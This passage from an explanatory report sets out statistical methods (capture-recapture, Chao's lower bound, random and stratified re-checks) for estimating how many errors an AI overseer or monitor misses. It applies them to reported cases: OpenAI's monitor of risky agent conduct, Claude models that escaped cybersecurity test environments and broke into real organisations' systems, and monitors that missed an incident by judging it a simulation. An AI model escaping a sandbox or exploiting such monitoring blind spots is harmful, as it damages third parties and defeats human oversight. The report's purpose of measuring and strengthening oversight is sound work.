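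A single number can summarise these departures from independence. Zhang, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *On some pitfalls of the log-linear modeling framework for capture-recapture studies*, define φ as the second channel's chance of finding a case that the first channel found, divided by its chance of finding one that the first missed. For the original lists of 40 and 30, where the auditors found 18 mistakes that users had not, the estimate becomes

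N = 40 + (18 × 40 / 12) × φ = 40 + 60φ

With φ at 1, the channels are independent and N is 100. If auditors are twice as likely to find a mistake that users found as one that users missed, N is 160. If they are half as likely, N is 70. All three values fit the two lists equally well, so the operator cannot use the lists to choose among them.

Capture-recapture seems never to have played a part in the debate about wrongful convictions. Zalman and Norris's review of published estimates lists no study that uses it, and no later study appears to use it either. Lists of exonerations would be poor detection channels anyway, because their compilers probably learn of many cases from the same news reports or from one another, and because DNA evidence makes some mistakes far easier to prove than others.

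### How much human and AI reviewers overlap

People and AI models would be good channels to compare if they missed different things. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests this in code review. The researchers collected 1,000 bugs from the histories of 98 open-source projects. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the code was merged, and people found the other half only later. The researchers then had AI agents review the original changes without telling them that a bug existed.

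The best agent, running Claude Opus 5, found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. Dividing the two gives a φ of 1.24. With 500 bugs in each group, the people had found 500, the agent found 719, and 398 were in both sets. The overlap formula gives

500 × 719 / 398 = 903

The estimate of 903 is about 10% below the true total of 1,000, but it understates the number of undiscovered mistakes by more than half. People and the agent had together found 821, which leaves 179 undiscovered, while the formula implies only 82. With the older Claude Opus 4.6, φ is about 1.6 and the estimated total falls to 808.

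These figures probably understate the problem, since somebody eventually noticed every bug in the set. Bugs that nobody has noticed may be hard for both people and agents to find. Compared with agents, human reviewers were also relatively better at finding maintainability problems and worse at finding severe bugs, so φ would depend on the mix of bugs.

The overlap can be very small when a find is defined more loosely. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) compared human and AI reviewers of research papers and found that they flagged largely different paragraphs. Entering those flags into the formula would produce a huge total even for a paper with few mistakes, because flagged paragraphs are not confirmed errors and reviewers looking for different things will seldom agree.

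An estimate can also come close to the truth without meeting the conditions. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, added one fault to each of 140 samples of scientific data. A program that applied rules from the data's documentation flagged 92 of them, an AI auditor flagged 65, and 45 were on both lists:

92 × 65 / 45 = 133

That is within 5% of the true total, even though the two channels' chances of detecting a fault varied with its type. The AI auditor found none of the 40 samples with duplicated rows or a shuffled column, and some kinds of fault were easier for it to find than for the program. The resulting errors happened to offset each other. An operator who did not know the true total could not have distinguished this estimate from one that was wrong by half.

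In another of Dong's experiments, two AI auditors read 110 faulty programs. GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 33 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 4, with one program flagged by both. The simple formula gives an estimate of 132, again fairly close to the truth, but with an overlap of one that accuracy is luck. Chapman's version gives 84, and the simple formula would have given 66 if both auditors had flagged two of the same programs.

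### Three or more channels

Additional channels allow an operator to measure some of the dependence between them. The usual tool is a log-linear model, which predicts how many mistakes each combination of channels will find. For three channels it is

log(expected count) = a + b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + b₃X₃ + c₁₂X₁X₂ + c₁₃X₁X₃ + c₂₃X₂X₃ + dX₁X₂X₃

Each X is 1 if that channel found the mistake and 0 if it did not. The b terms describe how much each channel finds, and the c terms describe how pairs of channels depend on each other. The count of mistakes that no channel found, where every X is 0, is exp(a). Three channels produce only seven observed counts, but the equation has eight unknowns, so analysts usually set d, the three-way interaction, to zero.

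A small example shows what that means. Here users, automated tests and a second monitor have found 58 mistakes between them:

| | Users and tests | Users only | Tests only | Neither users nor tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second monitor found it | 12 | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| Second monitor missed it | 4 | 10 | 10 | ? |

Among the mistakes that the second monitor found, users and tests tend to find the same ones. The odds that tests found a mistake are 12 to 8 if users found it too and 6 to 8 if they did not, so the odds ratio is 2. Setting d to zero means assuming that the same ratio holds in the second row. As *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) explains, this is weaker than assuming independence, but it still requires a certain symmetry between the odds ratios. The missing count is then

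2 × 10 × 10 / 4 = 50

If users and tests are instead independent among the mistakes that the second monitor missed, the count is 25. If the odds ratio there is 4, the count is 100. The table does not determine the odds ratio for the second row, because that ratio depends on the missing count. Jones and colleagues quote the statistician Cormack, who called the usual assumption an "act of faith".

The choice of model can change the estimate more than threefold. Jones and colleagues analysed 192,551 people in England whom drug-treatment, arrest or probation records identified as users of opiates or crack cocaine in 2009–10. Four log-linear models exactly reproduced the counts for all seven combinations of these records, but they estimated the total number of users at 288,000, 373,200, 404,000 and 927,000, with confidence intervals that did not overlap.

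The usual rule of setting the three-way interaction to zero gives an estimate of 927,000 users. This is more than three times the published estimate and implies that 2.7% of adults aged 15 to 64 used these drugs, which experts considered infeasible. With prison records added as a fourth list, the best-fitting model gave an even higher estimate of 1.6 million.

Analysts often use a score such as the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra terms, to choose between models. Zhang and colleagues object that such a score measures fit to the observed counts, while the estimate depends on an assumption about an unobserved count. An operator does better to start by considering how the channels work, for instance whether an alert from one prompts a search by another, and to report the estimates under several plausible assumptions.

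### Repeated readings and Chao's lower bound

An operator with only one good auditor can have it read the same approvals several times and count how often it finds each mistake. Let n be the number of different mistakes found, f₁ the number found exactly once and f₂ the number found exactly twice. *A covariate adjustment for zero-truncated approaches* (2009) gives the estimator proposed by the statistician Anne Chao:

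N = n + f₁² / (2f₂)

If every mistake were equally easy to find and the auditor had many chances to find it, the second term would give the number still hidden. If some mistakes are harder to find than others, the term underestimates that number, so the result is a lower bound on the total.

Take the 50 easy and 50 hard mistakes again and let one auditor read everything five times, with the same chances of 0.7 and 0.1 at each reading. On average it finds about 70 of the mistakes, 18 of them exactly once and 10 exactly twice. The formula gives

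70 + 18² / (2 × 10) ≈ 86

With only five readings, the second term should strictly be a fifth smaller, which makes the bound 83. With or without this correction, the bound is better than the 64 from two channels, but it accounts for roughly half of the about 30 hidden mistakes.

*Better lower bounds for missing species* (2016) points out that Chao's formula uses only the items seen once or twice and will fall far short when items differ greatly. Bugs in code seem to differ this much. *PROBE* (2026), which had coding agents search repeatedly for bugs, found that the results fitted a stable core of bugs that agents are likely to find plus an infinite pool of rare ones. If that holds for an overseer's mistakes, further readings will keep turning up a few more, and the operator should ask how many mistakes of a given seriousness remain instead of how many remain in total.

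False alarms can also turn the lower bound into an overestimate. If the auditor in the example flags six correct approvals once each, n becomes 76 and f₁ becomes 24, and the formula gives 105 when the true total is 100.

Repeated readings by one model may reveal few of the mistakes in a set of work, as Dong found with 110 faulty programs. An AI model wrote the programs, which passed the tests it could see but failed hidden ones. GPT-5.6 Terra flagged about 11% of them in a single reading, on average, and 30% (33 programs) in at least one of eight readings. A curve fitted to the eight readings levelled off at 31.5%, or about 35 programs. Dong treats that ceiling as an extrapolation because the eighth reading still flagged programs that the earlier ones had missed.

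The apparent ceiling of 35 applied only to one model with one set of instructions. The same model flagged 67 programs over eight readings after Dong added one sentence telling it to look for what the visible tests did not cover. Without that sentence, three models flagged 53 programs and missed 57 over twenty readings. Forty readings, which added more models and the extra instruction, missed 32.

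These auditors may be able to detect the faults in the 57 programs they missed. A fault with a 5% chance of detection at each reading has a 36% chance of being missed in all twenty readings, if they are independent. The readings here were not fully independent. Eight came from a model that gave nearly the same verdict every time, so Dong suggests counting the twenty as about thirteen.

Some of the 57 may also not be faulty. Two AI raters judged that in 44 of them the written specification did not determine what the hidden tests required. An operator who counts such cases as mistakes is judging the overseer by requirements it could not see.

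More readings also produce more false alarms. The twenty readings flagged 54 of 150 correct programs, or 36%, while the eight by GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 16%. Anyone who applies an overlap formula to unconfirmed flags from many AI auditors will count many mistakes that do not exist.

### OpenAI's monitor and employee reports

In March 2026, OpenAI published results from a monitor of the coding agents that its own staff use. The monitor runs on GPT-5.4 Thinking, reads each session, including the agent's reasoning, within 30 minutes of its end, and passes suspicious cases to people (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*). In five months it covered tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 conversations, many of them deliberate tests by staff, triggered moderate-severity alerts, and no real conversation triggered an alert at the highest severity level.

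OpenAI also said that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees separately reported, along with others that might have gone unnoticed. This is a capture-recapture result with two channels, and it is tempting to read it as one. Suppose, for illustration, that the monitor found 500 real cases of misbehaviour and employees reported 20, all among the 500. Then

N = 500 × 20 / 20 = 500

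The estimated number of undiscovered cases is zero. It would be zero for any number of employee reports, because that number cancels out of the formula, which would return 500 with one report or with a hundred.

The result deserves more confidence when there are more reports. A monitor that caught 86% of all cases would still have about a 5% chance of catching 20 out of 20 independent reports. With only five reports, a monitor that caught 55% of cases would have about the same chance of catching them all. Tarre doesn't say how many employee reports OpenAI had, so the claim that the monitor caught all of them is not enough to calculate a lower limit on its catch rate.

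A larger problem would remain even with hundreds of reports. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, argues that the monitor's match with employee reports gives outsiders little information if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. If the invented example included 1,000 further cases too subtle for either the monitor or the employees to catch, the monitor would still find 500 cases and employees would still report 20 of them. The formula would still give 500, although the true total would be 1,500.

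Adjusting φ does not help here because the formula multiplies φ by the number of cases that employees found and the monitor missed. That number is zero, so every finite φ gives an estimated total of 500. GovAI's objection corresponds to an infinite φ, where employees have no chance of finding what the monitor misses. The total could then be any number from 500 upwards.

The match with employee reports is still useful evidence, because an employee could have reported something the monitor had passed, which would have proved that the monitor misses things employees can see. But the match supports a claim only about conspicuous misbehaviour, which the monitor may well be good at catching.

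OpenAI's own account is more cautious than the naive calculation. The company said it could not yet measure the monitor's false-negative rate with confidence on open-ended real traffic, and that doing so would take more targeted tests. GovAI likewise recommends tests with realistic synthetic transcripts. OpenAI also said the monitor did not cover a small share of traffic, under 0.1%, mostly from unusual or local set-ups. Out of tens of millions of sessions, that could still be tens of thousands that the monitor had no chance to flag.

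### Making one channel a random sample

Even when some mistakes are easier to find than others, the overlap formula works if one channel is equally likely to find every mistake, however selective the other is. An operator can create such a channel by selecting approvals at random and having someone re-check each one thoroughly. The chance of selecting an approval doesn't depend on whether it contains an obvious mistake or whether anyone has reported it, so the random sample is independent of every other channel.

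Epidemiologists call this the anchor-stream design. Doerfler and colleagues used it to estimate how many of 1,029 breast cancer patients in the Atlanta area had suffered a recurrence. Validated hospital reports had identified 64. Specialists had also reviewed the full medical records of a random sample of 200 patients and found 31 recurrences, of which 12 were among the 64 and 19 were new.

The sample allows three estimates:

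| Method | Calculation | Recurrences | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample alone | 1,029 × 31 / 200 | 159.5 | 113 to 206 |
| Overlap, with Chapman's correction | 65 × 32 / 13 − 1 | 159.0 | 120 to 263 |
| Known cases plus scaled-up new ones | 64 + 19 × 965 / 188 | 161.5 | 130 to 204 |

In the last row, 965 is the number of patients who were not among the 64, and 188 is the number of those in the sample. This method gives the narrowest interval because it counts the 64 known recurrences and estimates only the rest. The overlap method does worst because it doesn't use the number of patients in the sample or in the whole group. The classic formula is valid when one channel is a random sample, but there are better formulas for that case.

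The same calculation works for an overseer. Suppose all the existing channels together have found 58 wrong approvals out of 10,000, and reviewers re-check a random 1,000. They find ten mistakes, of which six were already known and four are new. If the sample includes 994 of the 9,942 approvals with no known mistake, the total is

58 + 4 × 9,942 / 994 ≈ 98

The 95% interval is wide, roughly 69 to 160, because the estimate of hidden mistakes is based on only four finds. The random sample alone would give an estimate of 100, with an interval of about 48 to 184. The lower end of that interval is below the 58 mistakes the operator already knows about.

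Combining all the other channels into one list also removes the need for a log-linear model. The calculation uses only whether anyone had found a given mistake before the re-check, so it doesn't matter if users copy each other's complaints or a monitor alerts the auditors.

*A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (2022) recommends drawing the sample only after the other detection channel has closed, so that the selection cannot affect who comes forward. For an overseer, this means closing the list of reported mistakes before sampling its approvals. If users or auditors learn which approvals are in the sample while they can still file reports, they may check those more closely, which makes the overlap too large.

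The random sample can also correct for false entries on the other list. Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts*, studied the same cancer patients but started from hospital reports that nobody had validated. They used the sample to estimate what share of those reports were true:

N = reports × share that are true + new cases / sampling rate

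This gave 156.2 recurrences, close to the result from the validated reports. An operator with thousands of user complaints could therefore avoid having to investigate every one. If the sample happened to include 50 of the complaints and 40 proved justified, the operator would count 80% of all the complaints as real mistakes.

Doerfler and colleagues assume that the specialists classified every sampled patient correctly, but an overseer's reviewers may be less reliable. Suppose users have found 35 of the 50 easy mistakes and 5 of the 50 hard ones, and the reviewers recognise an easy mistake in the sample with probability 0.7 and a hard one with probability 0.1. The random sample alone then gives an expected total of 40, the overlap formula gives 64, and the combined method, usually the most precise, gives 55. All three fall well short of the true total of 100, because choosing approvals at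 random does not help the reviewers recognise the mistakes in them.

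## Correcting for selective checking and re-checking a random sample

Reviewers rarely choose at random which decisions to check. They check an overseer's flags because someone has to decide what to do about them, and they check approvals when they have time or when something seems odd. An error rate calculated from these checks can be badly wrong even if every check is right. If the operator knows how likely reviewers were to check each decision, weighting the checks accordingly can correct the estimate.

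### How checking the flags inflates the catch rate

Suppose an overseer judges 1,000 actions and flags 100 of them. Reviewers check all 100 flags and find that 60 of the actions were faulty. They also check 90 of the 900 approvals, picked at random, and find 3 faulty actions.

| | Actions | Checked | Faulty among the checked | Scaled up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Approved | 900 | 90 | 3 | 30 |
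| Total | 1,000 | 190 | 63 | 90 |

The reviewers know of 63 faulty actions, and the overseer flagged 60 of them, so its catch rate appears to be 60/63, or 95%. But the reviewers checked only a tenth of the approvals, so the 3 faulty approvals they found represent about 30. The overseer therefore caught 60 of about 90 faulty actions, or 67%.

Medical researchers call this verification bias. Doctors usually order a biopsy only after a positive screening test, so they seldom learn about the tumours the test missed, and the test looks better than it is.

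The uncorrected false-alarm rate errs in the other direction and is too high. The reviewers confirmed 40 false alarms and 87 sound approvals, which gives 40/127, or 31%. Scaling the 87 up to 870 gives 40/910, or 4.4%. The error share of approvals is 3/90, or 3.3%. It needs no correction, because it concerns only approvals and the reviewers checked a random sample of them.

When the chance of a check varies from one action to the next, the operator weights each faulty action by the inverse of its chance:

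estimated faulty actions = sum of 1/p over all actions that reviewers found faulty

Here p is the chance that reviewers would check that action. The catch rate is the same sum for flagged actions only, divided by the sum for all actions:

(60 × 1/1) / (60 × 1/1 + 3 × 1/0.1) = 60/90 = 67%

This is the same method used earlier to correct for deleted prototypes, except that it uses the chance of being checked instead of the chance of staying under observation. It works only if every decision has a known, non-zero chance of being checked.

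If reviewers choose which approvals to check by instinct, the chance that any given approval is checked is unknown. Suppose they had picked the 90 approvals that looked most suspicious and found 15 of the 30 faulty ones. Multiplying by ten would give 150 faulty approvals and a catch rate of 29%, which is as misleading as 95%.

If, say, 200 of the 900 approvals came from a system that keeps no logs, those 200 have no chance of being checked, and weighting can't correct for their absence. The operator can report an error rate for the other 700 and should say that nobody has measured the rate for the 200.

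Weighting also shows how uncertain the catch rate is. Finding three faulty approvals in a sample of 90 is consistent with about 6 to 85 among all 900, so the 95% interval for the catch rate runs from roughly 41% to 91%, which excludes the false figure of 95%.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that independent auditors pick important pieces of AI-assisted research and question the people responsible, to see whether they understand the work. Picking important pieces makes sense if the aim is to stop bad ones, but their failure rate would not apply to the rest of the research. An operator who also wants to estimate the overall failure rate can add a random sample and analyse it separately.

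### Blocked actions have no outcome

In the example, reviewers checked every flag, but many overseers block actions automatically and nobody reviews the blocks. A blocked action never runs, so no later user complaint or failed test will show the operator whether the block was right.

To estimate false alarms, reviewers re-check a random sample of the blocked actions. If the overseer blocks 400 actions and reviewers find that 10 of a random 40 were acceptable, about 100 of the blocks were false alarms. The reviewers have to judge each action from the record or run it in an isolated copy of the system. For low-risk actions, the operator can let a random few through and watch what happens.

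When people do look at every flag, they see all the false alarms and hardly any of the misses. Over time, this can change the overseer itself. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and U, 2026) studied nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of rules for detecting computer intrusions. Each rule raises an alert when an entry in a computer's log matches a pattern. If a rule raises too many false alarms, its maintainers can add an exclusion that makes it ignore a particular circumstance. For example, one rule that looks for password theft stopped raising alerts about a Windows program called taskhostw.exe.

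Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times. By a Kaplan-Meier estimate, 86.7% of exclusions were still in force after three years. About three quarters of the removals came within the first year, and almost none came after two years.

Dhananjeyan and U suggest that an exclusion removes the alerts that would have led someone to reconsider it, since people review a rule when it raises an alert. They did not measure this, but offer it as an explanation that fits the data. The maintainers' notes support part of it. Words such as "false positive" or "noisy" appeared in 30.9% of the notes on added exclusions that the authors could match, and in 3.0% of the notes on unrelated changes.

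A simpler explanation is that most exclusions are correct and nobody has a reason to remove them. The study can't rule this out, because whether an excluded program is harmless depends on the network where the rule runs. But there is some cause for concern, because 64.1% of the exclusions that name a file or folder would cover an attacker's program if the attacker, without special privileges, gave it the right name.

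Dhananjeyan and U did not find that maintainers were quicker to revisit exclusions on a rule that was the only one covering some method of attack. However, only 71 exclusions were of this kind, too few to rule out a moderate difference.

An operator who adjusts an AI overseer in response to complaints could produce the same drift. Users complain when the overseer blocks good work, so the operator raises the threshold for flagging. Complaints fall, and the miss rate rises without anyone noticing. Regularly re-checking a random sample of approvals gives the operator the feedback on missed errors that complaints don't provide.

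### The Virginia DNA study

The closest anyone has come to a random re-check of criminal convictions used old forensic samples from Virginia. The state's policy in the 1970s and 1980s led to the destruction of almost all forensic evidence, but some samples survived because Mary Jane Burton, a serologist (a specialist in blood and other body fluids), and the people she trained attached swabs and cuttings to their paper files. The laboratory assigned cases to its serologists at random, so Burton's cases should resemble the others.

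Virginia later ran DNA tests on the samples from 715 convictions for murder or sexual assault between 1973 and 1987, whether or not the convicted person had claimed to be innocent. Walsh, Hussemann and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the Prevalence of Wrongful Convictions*, describe this as the only known effort of its kind.

A DNA test does not simply return "guilty" or "innocent". The researchers sorted the convictions into four groups:

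- The test gave no usable result.
- The DNA strengthened the case against the convicted person.
- The DNA was not the convicted person's, but the facts of the case could explain that.
- The DNA was not the convicted person's, and this supported a claim of innocence.

Roman, Walsh and colleagues at the Urban Institute, a research organisation, published the first results in 2012. They put 38 of the 715 convictions (5%) in the last group. Murder cases seldom gave a usable result, so the sexual assault figures were more informative. The last group included 33 sexual assault convictions, which was 15% of the 227 sexual assault cases with a usable result and 8% of all 422.

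The 8% figure comes from counting every failed test as proof of guilt. Risinger avoided this error by leaving out convictions without DNA to test. The 15% figure is right if the convictions with failed tests were wrong as often as those whose tests worked.

The laboratory files contained little about the crimes, so Walsh and colleagues sought records from 56 courthouses, seven of which no longer had them. Five researchers then read the available records on 46 convictions where the DNA was not the convicted person's. Each researcher judged the cases alone before the group agreed on a conclusion.

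In one rape case, the researchers learned that a second defendant had testified that both men took part. The convicted man had confessed to attempted rape, and a urologist had testified that he might have been impotent at the time. Impotence could explain why his DNA was missing, so the researchers no longer counted the case as supporting innocence. They still counted another case as supporting innocence after learning that the defendant had at first denied any contact with the victim, who had been unsure when she picked him out of a line-up.

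Based on the court files, the researchers moved 14 convictions out of the group that supported innocence and none into it. The 14 comes from the report's text, but its table implies 12. The researchers also added five men whom earlier DNA tests on Burton's samples had cleared. The new result for sexual assault was 29 of 231 convictions with a usable test, or 12.6%.

### Failed tests and the "upper bound"

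The data now included 430 sexual-assault convictions, of which 199 had no usable test. Tests worked more often on cases less than 40 years old, and on convictions for rape than on those where murder was the most serious charge. Walsh and colleagues corrected for both differences with inverse probability weights and estimated a rate of 11.6% for all 430 convictions.

That is about 50 wrongful convictions, 29 of them identified and 21 assumed among the 199 failed tests. If none of the 199 were wrongful, the rate would be 6.7%, and if all of them were, it would be 53%. The second figure is implausible, but the range shows how much the estimate depends on the assumption that failed and successful tests differ only in the age of the case and the type of crime.

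Walsh and colleagues say their estimates may be an upper bound, because some of the 29 may have been guilty. The court files give good reason to think so. Of the 31 convictions remaining in the group (29 involving sexual assault), seven had no court file, and eight had files with nothing that could change the classification. Where files did contain relevant facts, those facts overturned about half of the earlier classifications. If such facts had overturned the same share of these 15, the rate would drop from 12.6% to about 9%.

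But the estimate is an upper bound only with respect to that one kind of error. Sampling error alone gives 29 out of 231 a 95% interval of about 9% to 17%, and the cases where testing failed could include more wrongful convictions than the weights account for.

The five added men also affect the rate. They belong in the data if Virginia would otherwise have tested their samples with the rest, and if nobody had run similar early tests that confirmed guilt. Walsh and colleagues found no sign of such tests. If all five men were convicted of sexual assault, excluding them would make the rate 24 out of 226, or 10.6%.

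The result applies to convictions for which physical evidence survived, the set defined in *Estimating the Prevalence of Wrongful Convictions, Virginia, 1973-1987* (Walsh, 2021), the catalogue entry for the data. To see whether other states might be similar, Walsh and colleagues compared how often courts dismissed felony cases in 1985. They did not find a significant difference between Virginia's dismissal rate of 33% and the state average of 16%. Even identical dismissal rates would be weak evidence of how often courts convict the wrong person.

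Despite these doubts, the study helps estimate how many wrongful convictions go undetected, which counts of exonerations cannot do. Earlier tests had cleared five men, compared with an estimated 50 wrongful convictions. If that estimate is right, Virginia would have missed nine out of ten if it had tested only the cases that someone had already questioned.

### Doing the same with an overseer's approvals

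An operator can do deliberately what Burton's habit allowed Virginia to do.

Re-checking cases later requires keeping the evidence. If storage is expensive, the operator can keep the evidence for a random share of cases, chosen at the time of approval. If the operator kept only the cases that look interesting, the others would have no chance of being checked later.

Once the cohort is closed, a computer draws the sample from the full list of approvals. Reviewers must not replace a difficult case with an easier one. The people who gave the approvals should know that a re-check may happen but not which approvals it will cover. Bodkin and colleagues cite experiments in which people who felt accountable verified automated decisions more carefully. Such care is welcome across all approvals, but the estimated error rate will be too low if people take it only with the sampled ones.

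The reviewers then need more to work with than the overseer had, such as more time, a stronger model, the chance to run the code, or facts that have emerged since. They also need the context. Deleting a database table looks like a serious fault until the reviewer finds the customer's message asking for it. Some of the actions that reviewers first judged sound should get the same second look, because otherwise the extra context can only lower the estimated error rate, as it did in Virginia.

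Reviewers should be free to answer "can't tell". The operator can then report a lower error rate that counts all those cases as sound, an upper rate that counts them all as faulty, and a weighted estimate between the two, like the 11.6%.

### How many approvals to re-check

Suppose reviewers re-check 300 approvals and find no faults. If 1% of all approvals were faulty, the chance of such a clean sample would be 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times, or 4.9%. The operator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error share is below about 1%. In general, after n checks without a fault,

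upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Getting the limit down to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean checks, and 0.01% takes 30,000.

When reviewers do find faults, the precision depends mainly on how many they find. For an overseer with an error share of 2%, typical results would be:

| Approvals re-checked | Faults found | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 0.2% to 7.0% |
| 500 | 10 | 1.0% to 3.6% |
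| 2,000 | 40 | 1.4% to 2.7% |

Quadrupling the number of checks roughly halves the width of the interval. The total number of approvals hardly affects the width unless the sample is a large share of them, so 500 checks give about as precise an estimate for ten million approvals as for 10,000.

### Checking some kinds of approval more heavily

An operator can often improve on this by dividing the approvals into groups, or strata, and sampling the riskier ones more heavily. Take an overseer with 200 wrong approvals out of 10,000, and suppose a second monitor rates 1,000 of the approvals as suspicious. These contain 120 of the faults, and the other 9,000 contain 80. Reviewers check 140 suspicious approvals and find 17 faults, then check 360 of the rest and find 3. The total is

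1,000 × 17/140 + 9,000 × 3/360 = 121 + 75 = 196

This gives an error share of 2.0%. Dividing 20 faults by 500 checks, without weights, would have given 4%.

The standard error of this design is about 0.52 percentage points, compared with 0.63 for 500 checks chosen at random from all approvals. Random checking would need about 200 more checks to match it. But the advantage disappears if reviewers spend too many checks on suspicious approvals. If they spent 400 of their 500 checks that way, the standard error would rise to about 0.86 points, because each fault found in the remaining 100 checks would count as 90 in the estimate.

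Dhananjeyan and U's study includes a real example of this risk. To count exclusions, they wrote a program that detects them in the history of each rule. One of them then judged 120 changes by hand, and could reach a verdict on 93. Of 58 changes that the program had counted as new exclusions, 48 really were, which implies about 1,359 genuine ones among the 1,642. The other 35 verdicts concerned changes that the program had not counted:

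| Program's verdict | Changes | Judged by hand | Missed exclusions | Scaled up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wider coverage with a safeguard | 73 | 5 | 1 | 15 |
| Rewrite with no net effect | 354 | 9 | 3 | 118 |
| Exclusion withdrawn | 304 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| No change to exclusions | 5,861 | 13 | 0 | 0 |

The program's estimated catch rate is therefore 1,359 / (1,359 + 133), or 91%. But that estimate depends heavily on 13 verdicts from a group of 5,861 changes. If one of the 13 had been a missed exclusion, it would have represented 451 missed exclusions and lowered the estimated catch rate to 70%. Finding no misses in 13 is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 21% in that group. Dhananjeyan and U report the 91% without an overall interval to avoid implying more precision than the design supports.

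The safest rule is to give every large group enough checks that one unexpected fault would not overturn the result.

### Faults that come in clusters

Faults often come in batches, for instance when an agent repeats one mistake throughout a work session. This isn't a problem if reviewers draw approvals one at a time from the whole list. But reading an approval in context takes effort, so reviewers may prefer to draw a whole session and check every approval in it.

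Those checks are worth less than they seem. If reviewers check m approvals per session, and ρ is the correlation between faults in the same session (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if a session is always entirely sound or entirely faulty), then

effective sample = number of checks / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If 300 checks find no errors but come from 30 sessions of ten, with a within-session correlation (ρ) of 0.5, the effective sample is 300/5.5, or about 55. The upper limit on the error share is then about 5%, instead of the 1% that 300 independent checks would give.

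Clustering also makes future error rates harder to predict. If one faulty template caused most of March's wrong approvals, a random sample from March can measure that month's error share accurately. But it will be a poor guide to April, when the template may be gone or replaced by a worse one.

### A re-check of 6,729 exclusions

Li, Sha and Chen (2026), in *TensorBound*, used a random re-check to evaluate a screening system made of AI models. They had collected 7,509 public reports to find one class of bug in the software that prepares and runs AI models. Every report received two separate model reviews, and a third settled disagreements. The models excluded 6,729 reports and passed on 780, of which people eventually confirmed 264 as cases of the bug.

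Excluding a report corresponds to approving an action, since nobody would normally look at it again. Li and colleagues fixed their rules and then drew 600 of the exclusions at random. Two people judged each one independently, without seeing what the models had decided. They agreed on 592 before any discussion, and in the end they found four genuine cases that the models had wrongly excluded:

6,729 × 4/600 ≈ 45 missed cases

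The 95% interval for the number of missed cases runs from 14 to 111. The models therefore caught about 264 of 309 genuine cases, or 85%, with an interval of 70% to 95%.

The same models look almost perfect by the other measure, because 99.3% of their exclusions were correct. Li and colleagues had decided beforehand that the screening would pass if the sample showed with 95% confidence that at least 95% of exclusions were correct, which allowed up to 21 mistakes in 600. With 21 mistakes, the estimate would have been 236 missed cases and a catch rate of only 53%. An operator who cares about missed faults should base the pass mark on the miss rate, especially when faults are rare.

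The 600 came in three batches of 200, which contained zero, three and one of the missed cases. The estimated total of missed cases would have been zero from the first batch alone and about 100 from the second alone.

A stratified sample might have given a more precise estimate. The two model reviews disagreed about 429 of the reports from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report bugs, and any of these that were excluded could have been sampled more heavily. Li and colleagues have published the totals but not the list of sampled reports or the individual judgements, so others can repeat the arithmetic but not the re-check.

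### Searching all the old logs again

Random samples are of little use for finding very rare faults. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its past cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, which made up three incidents, a Claude model had reached the internet and broken into the systems of real organisations. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed the break-ins.

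A random sample of 300 runs would have had about a 1.3% chance of including any of the six. Searching everything was the right method, and it was possible only because Anthropic had kept the transcripts. But a search doesn't show how many cases it missed.

The search missed some relevant transcripts because the AI agent used to locate them overlooked a set of tests that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered the gap in August while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluator, and found a fourth incident in those transcripts. A random sample of the transcripts the agent had located would have missed them too.

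Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

Like the match between OpenAI's monitor and employee reports, finding all four incidents again is weak evidence that the search would find others, because there were only four and Anthropic already knew what they looked like. A stronger tool can also share the overseer's weaknesses. In Anthropic's tests, new monitors that read a model's reasoning missed one of the incidents because that reasoning led them to classify the situation as a simulation.

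In a risk report published in August 2026, Anthropic described searching old logs for a different reason. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters that stop Claude from helping to make biological weapons did not run on the company's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of suspicious traffic, so Anthropic had to search the raw transcripts.

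It had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything that people had written on the platforms in that period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | Read by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | Not stated |
| Deliberate attempts to test the safeguards | 378 | 30, picked at random |
| Everyone else | 62 | All 62 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations might have had both harmless and harmful uses. The result for the 62 is as reliable as the readers' judgement. The 378 could still include up to about 34 problem cases, even though a random sample of 30 contained none.

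The Next Web mentions no check of transcripts that the model did not flag, and without one nobody can calculate how much the model missed. Anthropic could have had people read a random sample of them, but for harm this rare the result would have been nearly worthless. Even finding no harm in 3,000 exchanges would show only that fewer than 0.1% were harmful, which allows for up to 133,000 harmful exchanges. Reading the unflagged transcripts that the model rated closest to a flag would be a better use of the same effort, provided that missed cases tend to be among them. If the model rates some kinds of harmful request as safe, they will be scattered among the millions of others with that rating.

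## Measuring the miss rate with planted mistakes

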